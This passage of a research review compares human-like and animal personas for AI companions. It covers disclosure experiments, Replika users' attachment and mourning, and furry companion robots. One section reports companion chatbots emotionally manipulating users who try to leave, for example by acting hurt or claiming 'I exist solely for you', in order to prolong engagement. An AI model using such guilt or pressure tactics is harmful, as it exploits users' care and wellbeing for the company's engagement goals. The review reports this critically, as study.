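| Mechanical writing style | 4.05 | 4.47 |

Writing style made a difference of almost a full point overall. The picture alone had no significant effect, but its effect depended on the writing style (p = 0.032). People were more willing to disclose when the two matched. Chen and colleagues explain this by disappointment, because a human face leads people to expect human conversation and a mechanical reply lets them down. But neither the human picture's advantage with the human style (p = 0.23) nor its disadvantage with the mechanical style (p = 0.065) was significant by itself, though the evidence for the disadvantage was stronger.

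The two styles differed in more than how human they sounded. The human version invited the person to describe the problem and said that meditation might be boring but worth the effort, while the mechanical version cited an encyclopedia. People may simply have preferred the kinder chatbot. They also only watched someone else's conversation, so the ratings measure what they thought they would disclose.

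### What the matching result predicts for a talking cat

A cat that writes fluent English is a mismatch by Chen and colleagues' standard, since it combines a non-human picture with a human style. The closest case in their experiment, a robot that wrote like a person, scored 0.28 points below the matching human, which was not a significant difference. If people respond to the cat as they did to that robot, they should disclose slightly less to it than to the woman, or about as much.

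A designer could restore the match by making the cat write like a cat, with short sentences, purring noises and frequent changes of subject. Giving up the human style to do this would probably be a mistake, because the style mattered much more than the match. Li and colleagues' results suggest the same, since plain emotional language did more for Strider than horse emojis. However, Chen and colleagues' experiment did not test a playful non-human style. A cat that changes the subject while a user is confiding in it is annoying in a different way from a chatbot that writes "Please enter a question."

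The theory about disappointment could even favour the cat, because people expect little conversation from one. But people who grew up with cartoons expect a drawn cat to talk, so fluent speech may neither impress nor jar them. The matching result can't settle which is right, because the answer depends on what people expect of a cat in a chat window, and we can't learn that from a picture of a robot.

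A chatbot's writing style also affects how human its picture seems. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study rated the same human picture as more human-like when the chatbot wrote in the human style (4.72, compared with 3.98), and they also rated the robot picture higher with that style (3.08, compared with 2.44). A cat that talks like a sympathetic friend may therefore seem less like a cat, much as Strider's emotional wording made it seem more human.

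### Telling people that their partner is human

A label can change what people think they are talking to, even when the words and pictures stay the same. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues ran two randomised studies with 492 German students. Each student answered eight questions in writing and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some students got small-talk questions, while others got deeper ones, such as what their most treasured memory was.

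The partners were not really there. Six students had written the human answers in a laboratory beforehand, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written the others in February 2024 in the roles of six fictional students. Afterwards, participants rated closeness on a nine-step version of the overlapping-circles scale. These were the averages:

| What participants were told | Questions | Answers written by people | Answers written by AI |
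|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is human | Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Partner is human | Deep | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Partner is an AI | Deep | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The last row follows from the paper's other averages. When participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people after the deep questions (p = 0.028). The AI's answers contained a larger share of words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers had a larger share of these words. This is a plausible explanation, but it rests on only twelve sets of answers. The students in the laboratory may also have been guarded because they were in the same room as a stranger, which was not true of the language model.

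Kleinert and colleagues conclude that the AI created more closeness than the humans only when it was labelled human. On average, its lead of 0.63 points under the human label almost vanished under the AI label. But the test of whether the label had changed the lead was not significant (p = 0.155), so "only" is too strong. There is better evidence that the AI label reduced closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether an AI or a human had written the answers. Closeness still rose by about a point during conversations with the AI label.

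People also wrote less when they thought they were writing to an AI (182 words, compared with 198), but used the same share of personal words. They seem to have put in less effort without becoming more guarded. Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but dropped that measure because nearly half the participants handed over the maximum.

Guy Laban's earlier experiments found that people say more to a person than to a robot. He has since tested, with far fewer participants, how people respond to a chatbot labelled as human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment, which Gabriella Warren-Smith led. Twenty-two people talked to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as a human research assistant called Sam and the other as "Chatbot D12". Participants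 wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, but they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions to it. They did not trust either significantly more.

Most of the 22 people in the small study suspected that both partners were chatbots. Kleinert and colleagues, by contrast, excluded the few people who doubted that they were in a live conversation. If the small study is right, an introduction can make people more forthcoming even when they don't believe it. But the sample is too small to rely on, and everyone met both partners, which made the contrast obvious. The names also differed. "Chatbot D12" sounds like a piece of equipment, and people might have been just as forthcoming with a partner introduced as a chatbot called Sam.

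Nobody can mistake a cat persona for a human, but people who use a companion app generally know that a female character is artificial too, so both characters carry the AI label. The woman would inspire more closeness than the cat only if her face led people to treat her as human despite knowing better, much as "Sam" may have done. The weak effects of pictures in Stock's and Chen's experiments suggest that a face alone doesn't do this reliably.

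Participants who were told that Kleinert and colleagues' chatbot was an AI also had to accept an AI with a human biography, which is not much stranger than a horse that speaks English. The chatbot still gave a name, an age of 25 and a field of study, and answered personal questions as a student would.

### Warmth, competence and trust

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied what people respond to in a chatbot's writing. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show three levels of warmth and three levels of competence. Fifty-eight people asked it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated it after every two exchanges. Another 57 people used versions that varied in two kinds of empathy: working out what the user feels and seeming to share the feeling.

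Going from the lowest to the highest level changed the ratings, on seven-point scales, by this much:

| | More competence | More warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Closeness | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Human-likeness | Not significant | 1.3 |

Trust depended mostly on the chatbot's competence, while how human it seemed depended mostly on its warmth. Most of the gains came between the lowest and middle levels, so a chatbot has to avoid being cold or useless but gains little from being effusive. Empathy showed a similar pattern. Users trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it was better at working out what they felt. When it seemed to share the feeling, they trusted it no more, but they found it more human-like and felt slightly closer to it.

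The large effect on trust isn't very surprising, since few people would trust a chatbot instructed to be incompetent. The closeness ratings are weak evidence about companions because people gave them after only two exchanges. Even on the topics of relationships and healthy living, closeness averaged only 2.5 out of 7 in the warmth and competence group.

People probably expect a cat to be warmer than a search engine and worse at expert advice. If a cat persona changes only how warm the chatbot seems, these results suggest that it should affect closeness more than trust, and that users should trust the cat about as much as the woman when its answers are as good. This is an extrapolation, because Kadambi and colleagues changed what the chatbot wrote and used no pictures or animal characters. Adding a cat picture to the same text may not make the text seem warmer.

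Friendliness can still affect trust indirectly. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a language model that complimented users gave them a stronger sense of social presence than a neutral one did (4.10 versus 3.56), and people who felt more presence also trusted the model more. This link was stronger for trust based on feeling than for trust based on judgement. The study randomly assigned the compliments but not the feeling of presence, so the link between presence and trust is only a correlation. It still suggests a risk with cute characters, since people may be less suspicious of flattery from a cat than from a salesman, and they could come to trust the cat more than the quality of its advice justifies.

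### Wysa, the penguin

Wysa, a mental-health app available since 2017, presents its chatbot as a penguin. It is probably the best-known case of people telling their troubles to a talking animal on a screen. The chatbot suggests exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as finding another way to see a bad situation, and the app also offers support from a human.

*Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* examines whether users perceive a therapeutic alliance with the chatbot and whether that alliance changes over time. A therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between a client and a therapist, which includes a personal bond and agreement about the goals and methods of treatment. The researchers predicted that users' alliance scores would be comparable to those of patients who see a therapist face to face, and that the scores would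 improve with use.

Neither prediction is about Wysa's penguin character. Even if users felt as close to Wysa as patients do to their therapists, the study could not show that the penguin was the reason, because it did not test a version with a human face or no face. Users might like the exercises, the wording or being able to get a reply at three in the morning. The app also requires no registration, and anonymity alone could make people more willing to confide. Comparing Wysa's scores with those from face-to-face therapy would not isolate the penguin's effect either, since a human therapist differs from Wysa in almost every way, including price.

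This kind of bond is also narrower than attachment. A client can agree with a therapist about goals and feel respected without missing the therapist between appointments. Still, alliance measures come closer than most chatbot measures to assessing whether a companion helps when someone is upset, which is part of being a safe haven.

The company could run the missing experiment cheaply by showing new users either the penguin or a drawn human, keeping the text the same, and comparing alliance scores and how often people came back after a bad day.

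### Recent experiments with animal characters

Several recent projects give a language model an animal character. In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Peng had 42 people each meet three virtual doctors, one shaped like a human, one like an animal and one like an object. They recorded participants' emotions, opinions, heart rate and eye movements. This is close to the comparison between the woman and the cat, and eye-tracking can show whether people look at the character at all, which Stock and Chen could only assume. But people want competence from a doctor, so an animal may do worse in this comparison than it would in one between companions.

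In *Can AI Friends Promote Human Prosocial Behavior?*, a master's thesis from Taiwan, Wu (2026) randomly assigned visitors at a virtual exhibition about stray animals to one of four conditions, including one with an animal-like AI friend. The main outcome is willingness to donate to the strays. As with Strider, the character's species is related to the cause, so an animal guide could raise donations by reminding visitors of the animals that need help, even if nobody cared about the guide.

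*Act-as-Pet* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested language models rather than their users. It gave 28 models more than 7,500 tasks in which the model played a pet, such as planning its day, recalling earlier events or comforting its owner. The models did worse on tasks that needed a grasp of complex emotions or a long memory. The rankings are out of date because better models have since replaced those tested. The scoring is a more lasting problem, because it relied mainly on how closely a reply resembled a reference answer, and an owner might well prefer a different reply.

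None of these three projects tests attachment over time. Zhang and colleagues' measures can show whether someone is calm or interested while talking to an animal doctor, Wu's outcome concerns other animals, and Guo and colleagues had no users who could grow attached. A user who has talked to a cat character about her divorce for six months might miss it badly if the company replaced it with a human character that remembered every conversation, or she might hardly mind if she valued being remembered.

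## Replika: a human-like companion measured against pets

Replika's users talk to a human-like character, often every day, and researchers have asked some of them whether they would mourn it more than a pet. This differs somewhat from the comparison between the woman and the cat, because a pet, unlike Replika, is alive. But it concerns companions that people chose and use at home, rather than chatbots that participants used briefly in experiments.

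### How Replika builds a relationship

Denise Marigold, a happily married relationship researcher, created an AI boyfriend with her husband's approval. She bought a Replika Pro subscription, chose the avatar of an attractive middle-aged man, named him Nate and chatted with him for several weeks (Marigold and Logel, 2026, *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling*).

Users also choose their relationship with the character. Scientific American reports that Replika offers several relationship types and charges extra for some, such as partner and spouse. Users can write a backstory that gives the character "memories". Some companions come with a family history, and others claim to have anxiety or depression.

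Replika remembers what its user says and expresses feelings. In *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, an analysis of Replika reviews, users wrote that it listened, remembered and was there when their friends were busy. One reviewer's Replika said it liked the reviewer's personality, and some users found such human behaviour creepy.

Replika is always available, so users can easily keep it close. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, cites interviews with 14 users who talked to Replika daily, for minutes or hours. Some kept the app open while they worked. Tamagotchi owners could also keep their pet with them while working, but dog owners seldom can.

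### Closeness and expected mourning

De Freitas and colleagues published the main study of these bonds, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. The preprint *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes their user surveys in detail.

In one survey, 101 people recruited from Reddit forums about Replika rated their relationships with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand, a favourite app and Replika. They rated closeness on the overlapping-circles scale, and support and satisfaction out of 100. Replika scored significantly higher on all three measures than the close friend and everything else except the family member.

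The researchers point out that their sample was unusual. Participants felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as they did to apps and brands. The survey also did not include pets, so it cannot show whether people feel closer to Replika than to a pet.

A further survey did include pets. With help from Replika's chief executive, the researchers recruited 120 users through the company's official Reddit and Discord channels. The participants imagined that each of seven things had ceased to exist and that they could never interact with it again. They then rated two statements about mourning, that they would mourn the loss and that life would have less meaning, and two about disappointment and frustration. The preprint gives these averages out of 100:

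| | Mourning | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Replika | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Favourite brand | 46.6 | 63.8 |

Users expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet (by about 0.45 standard deviations). They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika (75.4), but to mourn Replika more. So they were probably not just using "mourn" to mean annoyance at losing a useful product.

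These are predicted feelings, and they come from active users who follow the company's own channels. Someone who deleted Replika after a week would presumably mourn it very little. The comparison with pets is also weakened because nearly all the participants (98%) had owned a pet and many must have lost one, so they could answer from memory about the pet but mostly had to guess about Replika.

People also mourn a pet partly for its own sake, because it has lost its life or suffered at the end. A user who thinks Replika feels nothing mourns only her own loss. The pet's higher score may therefore reflect moral concern as well as attachment, and it is no reason to expect that users would mourn a chatbot more if it had the character of a cat.

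### Two updates that changed the character

Replika's users have also experienced something like a real loss. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data because of the risk to minors. The company then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and characters that had flirted back answered "let's change the subject". In late March, it let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version. Italy fined the company 5 million euros in 2025 after an investigation.

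The researchers compared Reddit posts from before and after this change, and did the same for OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had announced that update in advance, but many users found the new model colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) gives the results for 54,861 posts written within 30 days of either update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

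The preprint analysed 12,793 posts about the Replika update and found a smaller rise, of about 11 percentage points, in the daily share of negative posts. The two versions presumably selected or classified the posts differently, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. A seasonal dip in mood can't explain the rise, because the share hardly changed over the same weeks of 2022.

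Some of this anger surely came from customers losing a feature they had paid for. But users also wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* summarises a survey from the same project, in which users who thought the character's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. This resembles Ainsworth's test of an affectional bond, since these users did not accept the companion as the same partner even though it had the same name and face.

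*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and over 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes other users who try to prevent such losses by writing behavioural instructions to keep a companion's personality stable through model updates. According to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), no platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

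The ChatGPT update is a better guide than the Replika one to how people would react if an animal character changed. Replika users took the end of erotic roleplay as a sexual rejection, which few people would expect from an animal character. But a cat character could turn cold overnight, as GPT-5 seemed to, and its owner might well feel that her cat had been replaced by a different one.

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four markers of attachment, but other psychologists disagree. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

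The evidence is uneven across the markers. Daily use and the reaction to updates are fairly good signs of proximity maintenance and separation distress, at least among enthusiasts. As evidence of a safe haven, De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. But feeling less lonely after a chat doesn't show that someone seeks out one particular partner when upset. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned person relieved loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the weakest. He also cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion, which fits the review's doubts about addiction.

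### Five kinds of attachment target

In the same working paper, De Freitas compares AI companions with other things people get attached to. A tick below means that he considers the feature at least partly present:

| | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | People | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Seems to understand feelings | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
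| Available on demand | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Seems to have an inner life | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Affirms the person's feelings | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unlikely to judge | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Calls for care | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Pets and AI companions are more reliably available and nonjudgmental than people, and both call for care. Unlike a pet, a chatbot also seems able to understand what someone says and affirm it in words.

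De Freitas describes the entries as "ideal-typical", and they don't come from people rating all five targets on the same scale. There is evidence for some of them. In the loneliness experiments, the chatbot helped mainly because people felt heard, which supports the tick for understanding. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, report that positive reviews of companion apps often mention that the apps don't judge and are available around the clock.

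Other entries look more like assumptions. A dog is not available on demand to an owner at the office, while a husband in the next room is. Objects get no tick for being non-judgmental, although a diary cannot judge its owner. Roomba owners rescued their robots from under the furniture, so objects can call for care too. Many dog owners would dispute that a dog doesn't notice when they are sad. The chatbots' tick for an inner life is also doubtful, because most of the companion users interviewed by Chiu and Foote (2026) did not regard the AI as conscious.

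In the table, AI companions get seven ticks, while pets and people get five each. De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine so many of these features. Yet in his surveys, users felt less close to Replika than to a family member and expected to mourn it less than a pet. Either some features matter much more than others or the table omits important ones. Possible omissions include touch, a shared history, and the belief that the other really has feelings.

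The table still helps us think about an animal persona. If Replika's software spoke as a cat, it would still understand, affirm and answer at midnight, so it would get the same seven ticks as the woman. A robot cat that only purred would get the same five as a pet. De Freitas's account therefore implies that a companion's ability to talk should matter a great deal and its species hardly at all. That prediction is worth testing, although the ticks may not show differences of degree, since a kitten probably elicits care more strongly than an adult woman does.

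### Pleading with users who say goodbye

Companies that earn money from engagement have a reason to make conversations hard to leave. De Freitas thinks some do this by activating the user's caregiving system. When the user says goodbye, the chatbot acts hurt or abandoned, and the user stays to comfort it. A user who also gets comfort from the chatbot has two reasons to stay.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) analysed 1,200 farewells to companion apps and found one of six manipulative tactics in the responses to 37% of them. One chatbot wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?" and another described grabbing the user's wrist. The tactics appeared after an exchange of only four messages, so users could encounter them before building a relationship with the chatbot. Five apps used them, but a sixth, the wellness app Flourish, never did.

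The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Participants who received manipulative farewells stayed longer and wrote more, with up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The typical effect was smaller.

These results show that the messages work, but not that they work by making people want to care for the chatbot. Some of the tactics have nothing to do with need. A hint that the user is about to miss something appeals to curiosity, and grabbing her wrist is closer to a threat. The 37% therefore overstates how often chatbots present themselves as needing care. People may also write back because they are annoyed, so the extra messages don't measure how many people felt responsible for the chatbot.

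*Harmful Traits of AI Companions (2025)* analyses four traits in detail, including a tendency to make users protective and the lack of a natural end to the relationship. Its causal claims are also hypotheses, so this agreement is not an empirical finding.

A chatbot that pleads with its user not to leave differs from a Tamagotchi because the user can satisfy it only by staying. A Tamagotchi's owner can feed it when it beeps for food and then get on with her day.

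### Testing the account with a kitten

De Freitas makes two untested predictions. The first is that making people more attached to a companion, for example through personalisation or repeated conversations, will make its distress more effective at keeping them from leaving. The second is that when people see less of their friends because of an AI companion, guilt about leaving it and a sense of responsibility for it will explain part of the change, even after researchers account for the comfort it gives.

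An animal persona would help test the first prediction. Researchers could give the same chatbot the character of a kitten, a grown cat or a woman. Some participants would talk to it daily for three weeks, and others would meet it only on the last day. When they said goodbye, it would reply neutrally, act distressed or hint at news it had not yet shared. If De Freitas is right, the distressed reply should keep the three-week users talking longest. It should also work best for the kitten, since infantile features invite care, while the hint of news should work about equally well for all three characters. If both replies worked best for the kitten, people might simply like it more than the other characters.

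To test the second prediction, every participant could have the same cat for a month. One version would comfort its owner and regularly ask for food or reassurance, while the other would comfort its owner without asking for anything. Both versions would need to take up the same amount of time, because extra time spent with the cat would leave less time for friends. Varying the need directly is better than measuring guilt and adjusting for it statistically, since people who feel guilty easily may also treat their friends differently. A cat suits this experiment because people expect it to want feeding, whereas a human character who keeps asking for reassurance may seem manipulative or unwell.

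Any such study would have to rule out simpler ways in which AI replaces human company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, and some of those who gave it up described asking other people for help instead. AI can therefore reduce human contact even when users are not taking care of it.

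### How the bonds develop

*My Boyfriend is AI* analyzed top posts from a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members and found that relationships often grew out of practical use of a chatbot, without the user looking for a companion. In these cases, users began talking to the chatbot before it had a character, so the character's initial appearance can't have attracted them.

A name and a place among someone's contacts may help turn a tool into a character. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, describe Liv, an assistant that Borges built and added to group chats with his friends. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. The evidence is one builder's experience and twelve interviews, but the friend's reaction is striking because she had not chosen or customised Liv.

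Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of AI companions and then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the chatbot differently from their own companion. By the third week, their views of it had moved significantly closer to how they saw their companion.

If users carry over their impressions of an existing companion to a new one, the new character's appearance may matter most in the first few sessions. Many of the experiments with pictures and cat ears would then be a poor guide to long-term use, because they would measure the effect of appearance when it is strongest. But the new chatbot was deliberately plain. Users might be less likely to treat a vivid cat character as another version of their AI boyfriend, and people who have never had a companion would have no earlier impression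 to carry over.

*Aalto University's AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time (2026)* describes a study that combined Replika users' social media posts with 18 interviews. The bonds went through stages similar to those of human relationships, and the users' posts showed more signs of distress. Since people often turn to Replika during a hard time, such as after a death in the family, some might have become more distressed even without it.

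### Trusting the character but not the company

Everything a user tells Replika also goes to the company that runs it. Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 people aged 18 to 44 who used companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika, about how they dealt with this. They generally trusted the character and were sceptical of the company.

Replika users had good reasons to feel safe with the character. One said that Replika was "just a bot, so she's not going to judge you", and that there was no risk of her telling anybody. A chatbot doesn't know the user's friends, so it can't gossip to them as another friend could. People confide in dogs for much the same reasons, but Replika's character has a human face. A cat persona may therefore add less than it seems to, because users who know that the human-like character is software already feel unjudged.

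The users kept some information from the company. Four gave fake names, one used a separate email address, and several withheld photos or their full names. They considered text safer because they thought nobody could trace it to them. This seems too optimistic, since someone who describes her divorce, illness and job has probably identified herself to anyone who knows her, whatever name she used.

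Several participants worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much data. This makes sense if the memories are what make the character theirs. Valuing those memories also gives attached users a reason to disclose more, since the companion can only remember what they tell it. Real dogs, by contrast, don't remember what their owners tell them or expect them to disclose anything.

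The participants were also more careful with ChatGPT, which one called a "very intelligent box". The companion's friendliness and memory made it feel more like a person. Some participants said this led them to share more than they had intended, and a cat could easily have the same effect.

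## Moflin, Familiar and other furry robots that do not speak

Users interact with Replika almost entirely through words, but several newer AI companions make only animal noises. The Japanese electronics company Casio sells Moflin, a small furry robot that Fast Company Middle East calls "essentially a robot guinea pig". Another Japanese company, Groove X, launched Lovot, a warm robot on wheels, in 2019. In May 2026 Colin Angle, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba, unveiled a prototype of the Familiar, a furry robot on four legs. *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots* (Crowe, 2026) reports that it should go on sale in 2027.

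| | Moflin | Lovot | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 18 cm long | 43 cm tall, 4.2 kg | Dog-sized |
| Movement | Turns and tilts its head | Rolls about and moves its arms | Walks, wiggles its ears, wags its tail |
| Main sensors | Microphone, touch, light, motion | Camera, touch, distance, temperature | Two cameras, microphones, touch-sensitive coat |

Descriptions of the Familiar's size vary. Crowe compares it to a small dog, AP's *AI Household Robot* (2026) to a bulldog, and TechRadar's *This is the robot I wanted to build forever* to a collie.

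### Warmth, touch and a changing personality

Moflin's software tracks a simulated emotion, which Casio shows as a point on a map with regions such as anxious, lonely, calm and happy. Petting and talking to the robot move the point, and Casio says the emotions develop as the owner spends more time with it. Ngo (2025), in *AI robot pet Moflin charms Japan with its adaptive personality*, reports that the robot gradually learns who its owner is and can display more than four million personality traits. That number probably counts combinations of internal settings, because a robot that can only move its head and squeak has no way to make four million personalities look different.

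Lovot relies more on its body. It is as warm as human skin, follows people with its camera and raises its arms for a hug. If someone rubs its belly, it slowly closes its eyes and makes breathing sounds. On the product's website, Groove X calls this a "slow relation", a bond that deepens through unhurried daily contact, and says the robot satisfies people's desire to nurture and feel needed. The company is thus openly appealing to the caregiving system, although a warm hug could also comfort the owner.

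The Familiar has the most elaborate software. An AI model trained on thousands of very short stories uses what the robot sees and hears to choose a general action, such as greeting its owner. A second program turns that choice into goals, and a third moves the body. IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot Founder Wants to Put a Robotic Familiar Into Your Home* (2026) points out that the robot could probably understand and obey everything its owner said, but that doing so would ruin the impression that it has wishes of its own. Sony's engineers made the first AIBO hesitate for much the same reason.

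All this describes what the makers want to happen. Reviewers disagree about whether it does happen with Moflin, the only one of the three that is both new and on sale. Fast Company Middle East's reviewer found it nearly impossible to resist, and noticed a wider range of noises and movements over the following days. The reviewer in The Verge's *Life with Casio Moflin Robot AI Pet* found that a Moflin named Kevin felt like a chore, and kept moving it farther away. The reviewer's friend scraped her cheek on the zip while cuddling it.

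### Why the designers left out speech

Angle told IEEE Spectrum that no AI can yet talk to people in a "safe, responsible fashion". A robot that cannot speak can't give its owner false information about her medicines or disappoint her by forgetting her sister's name.

He avoided real species for a similar reason. "If I try to make a robot dog, I disappoint," he told Crowe. The Familiar is an abstract bear, and IEEE Spectrum compares this choice to Paro's seal and Pleo's dinosaur. But the families who borrowed a Pleo still complained that it did not walk about or fetch like a dog. The Familiar follows people around the house and goes for walks, so owners will probably compare it with a dog too. TechRadar's writer called it "dog-like" after watching a video. Moflin and Lovot may disappoint fewer owners, since hardly anyone expects a ball of fur or a wheeled creature with stubby arms to fetch.

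A robot can also give bad advice without speaking. The Familiar's makers want it to notice when its owner has spent too long on her phone and coax her into doing something else, which is in effect advice to stop. If she is texting a friend whose mother has just died, that advice is wrong, and she can't easily explain why to a robot designed to act as if it doesn't follow orders.

Avoiding speech did not keep earlier robots on the market either. IEEE Spectrum's *Mayfield Robotics Announces Kuri, a $700 Home Robot* describes a home robot that understood speech but answered in beeps, unlike its talking rival Jibo. The companies behind both robots went out of business. IEEE Spectrum attributes the failure of that generation of robots mainly to people losing interest, a problem that designers can't fix just by removing a robot's voice.

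The greatest cost of silence is that the robot cannot show that it has understood. In the experiments De Freitas cites, chatbots relieved loneliness mainly because people felt heard. A Familiar that nuzzles its owner after a bad day shows at most that it has noticed she is upset. It would presumably do the same whether she had missed a train or lost her job. People do find comfort in dogs that know no more than this, but the comfort is of a different kind, and someone who wants to talk through a decision will have to go elsewhere. (The makers might consider that an advantage.)

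Owners may also struggle to tell what a wordless robot is expressing. Casio's app helps by displaying Moflin's current emotion, but owners then learn the emotion from a phone rather than from the robot itself.

### Hormones, stress and loneliness in Lovot owners

The most detailed measurements come from *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships* (Imamura, Gozu and colleagues, 2023), which compared 24 women who had lived with a Lovot for more than two months to 23 who had never had one. Each woman spent 15 minutes with a Lovot in a mock living room, and the owners brought their own. The researchers chose 15 minutes because people in a preliminary study got bored after 20.

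They measured the bonding hormone oxytocin and the stress hormone cortisol. These are the averages:

| | Owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin in morning urine over three days (pg/mL) | 2,289 | 1,051 |
| Oxytocin before and after the 15 minutes (pg/mL) | 1,972 → 2,078 | 937 → 1,003 |
| Cortisol in saliva before and after (μg/dL) | 0.20 → 0.11 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| Time spent hugging the robot (seconds) | 39.8 | 5.2 |
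| Time spent stroking it (seconds) | 358 | 348 |
| Loneliness score | 41.1 | 35.4 |

The owners' morning oxytocin was more than twice as high as the other group's, but the study cannot show that Lovot raised it, because nobody measured the owners before they bought their robots. Women with high oxytocin might be more inclined to want one. Fifteen minutes with a Lovot did not raise oxytocin significantly in either group. The gap between the groups is also about three standard deviations, which is extraordinarily large for a study of this kind, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it much.

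It is also unclear how oxytocin levels relate to a bond with a robot. Imamura and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten minutes with a robot pet lowered oxytocin in people's saliva, even though they felt less pain and stress.

The cortisol result is more convincing. Cortisol fell significantly in both groups, and in a further comparison it did not change in non-owners who spent the time without a Lovot. But the study did not compare Lovot with a soft toy, and the Queensland trial of Paro showed that a soft toy can match much of a robot's apparent effect. The response may not depend on a robot. In *Neurohormonal responses to human-animal and human-robotic dog interaction*, cortisol fell in 42 people whether they sat quietly with their own dog, an unfamiliar dog or a robot dog.

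Lovot's website advertises the result as "15 minutes together, less stress". The non-owners, who most resemble a first-time customer, did not report feeling significantly less anxious after their 15 minutes. Kaname Hayashi, the chief executive of Lovot's maker, Groove X, is one of the paper's authors, and others work for the cosmetics company Shiseido, where the study took place.

The study doesn't support the idea that Lovot makes people less lonely. Owners were, if anything, lonelier than non-owners, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.0875). Lonely women may be more likely to buy a Lovot, so the result doesn't show that the robot makes loneliness worse.

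Owners showed some signs of attachment. They hugged the robot for longer than non-owners did, copied its movements more often and scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional dependence on a pet. They also arrived more anxious, which Imamura and colleagues suggest may be because they had been separated from their Lovots. That explanation is weak, because the owners were still more anxious after a reunion with their robots (39.6) than the non-owners had been before meeting one (35.1). The owners may just have been more anxious people.

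Imamura and colleagues recommend measuring people before they get a Lovot and following them for at least six months. Such a trial should assign the robot at random and give the comparison group a warm soft toy. Murayama and Takase note that most studies of social robots and loneliness took place in care facilities in Western countries, and they ran a randomised trial with older people living at home in Japan. Researchers should also run one with younger buyers. *It's always happy to see me* (Hung, Wong and colleagues, 2025) examines how older adults in long-term care experience Lovot, but their experiences are a poor guide to how the robot affects a 35-year-old office worker.

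There is less evidence for Moflin's benefits. Casio says that it helps relieve stress and anxiety. Since February 2026, Casio has supplied Moflins to Jikei University Hospital in Tokyo to keep children company, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026). The hospital's use of them suggests that staff see some value in them, but it doesn't show whether they reduce the children's stress.

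### Choosing a robot over a living pet

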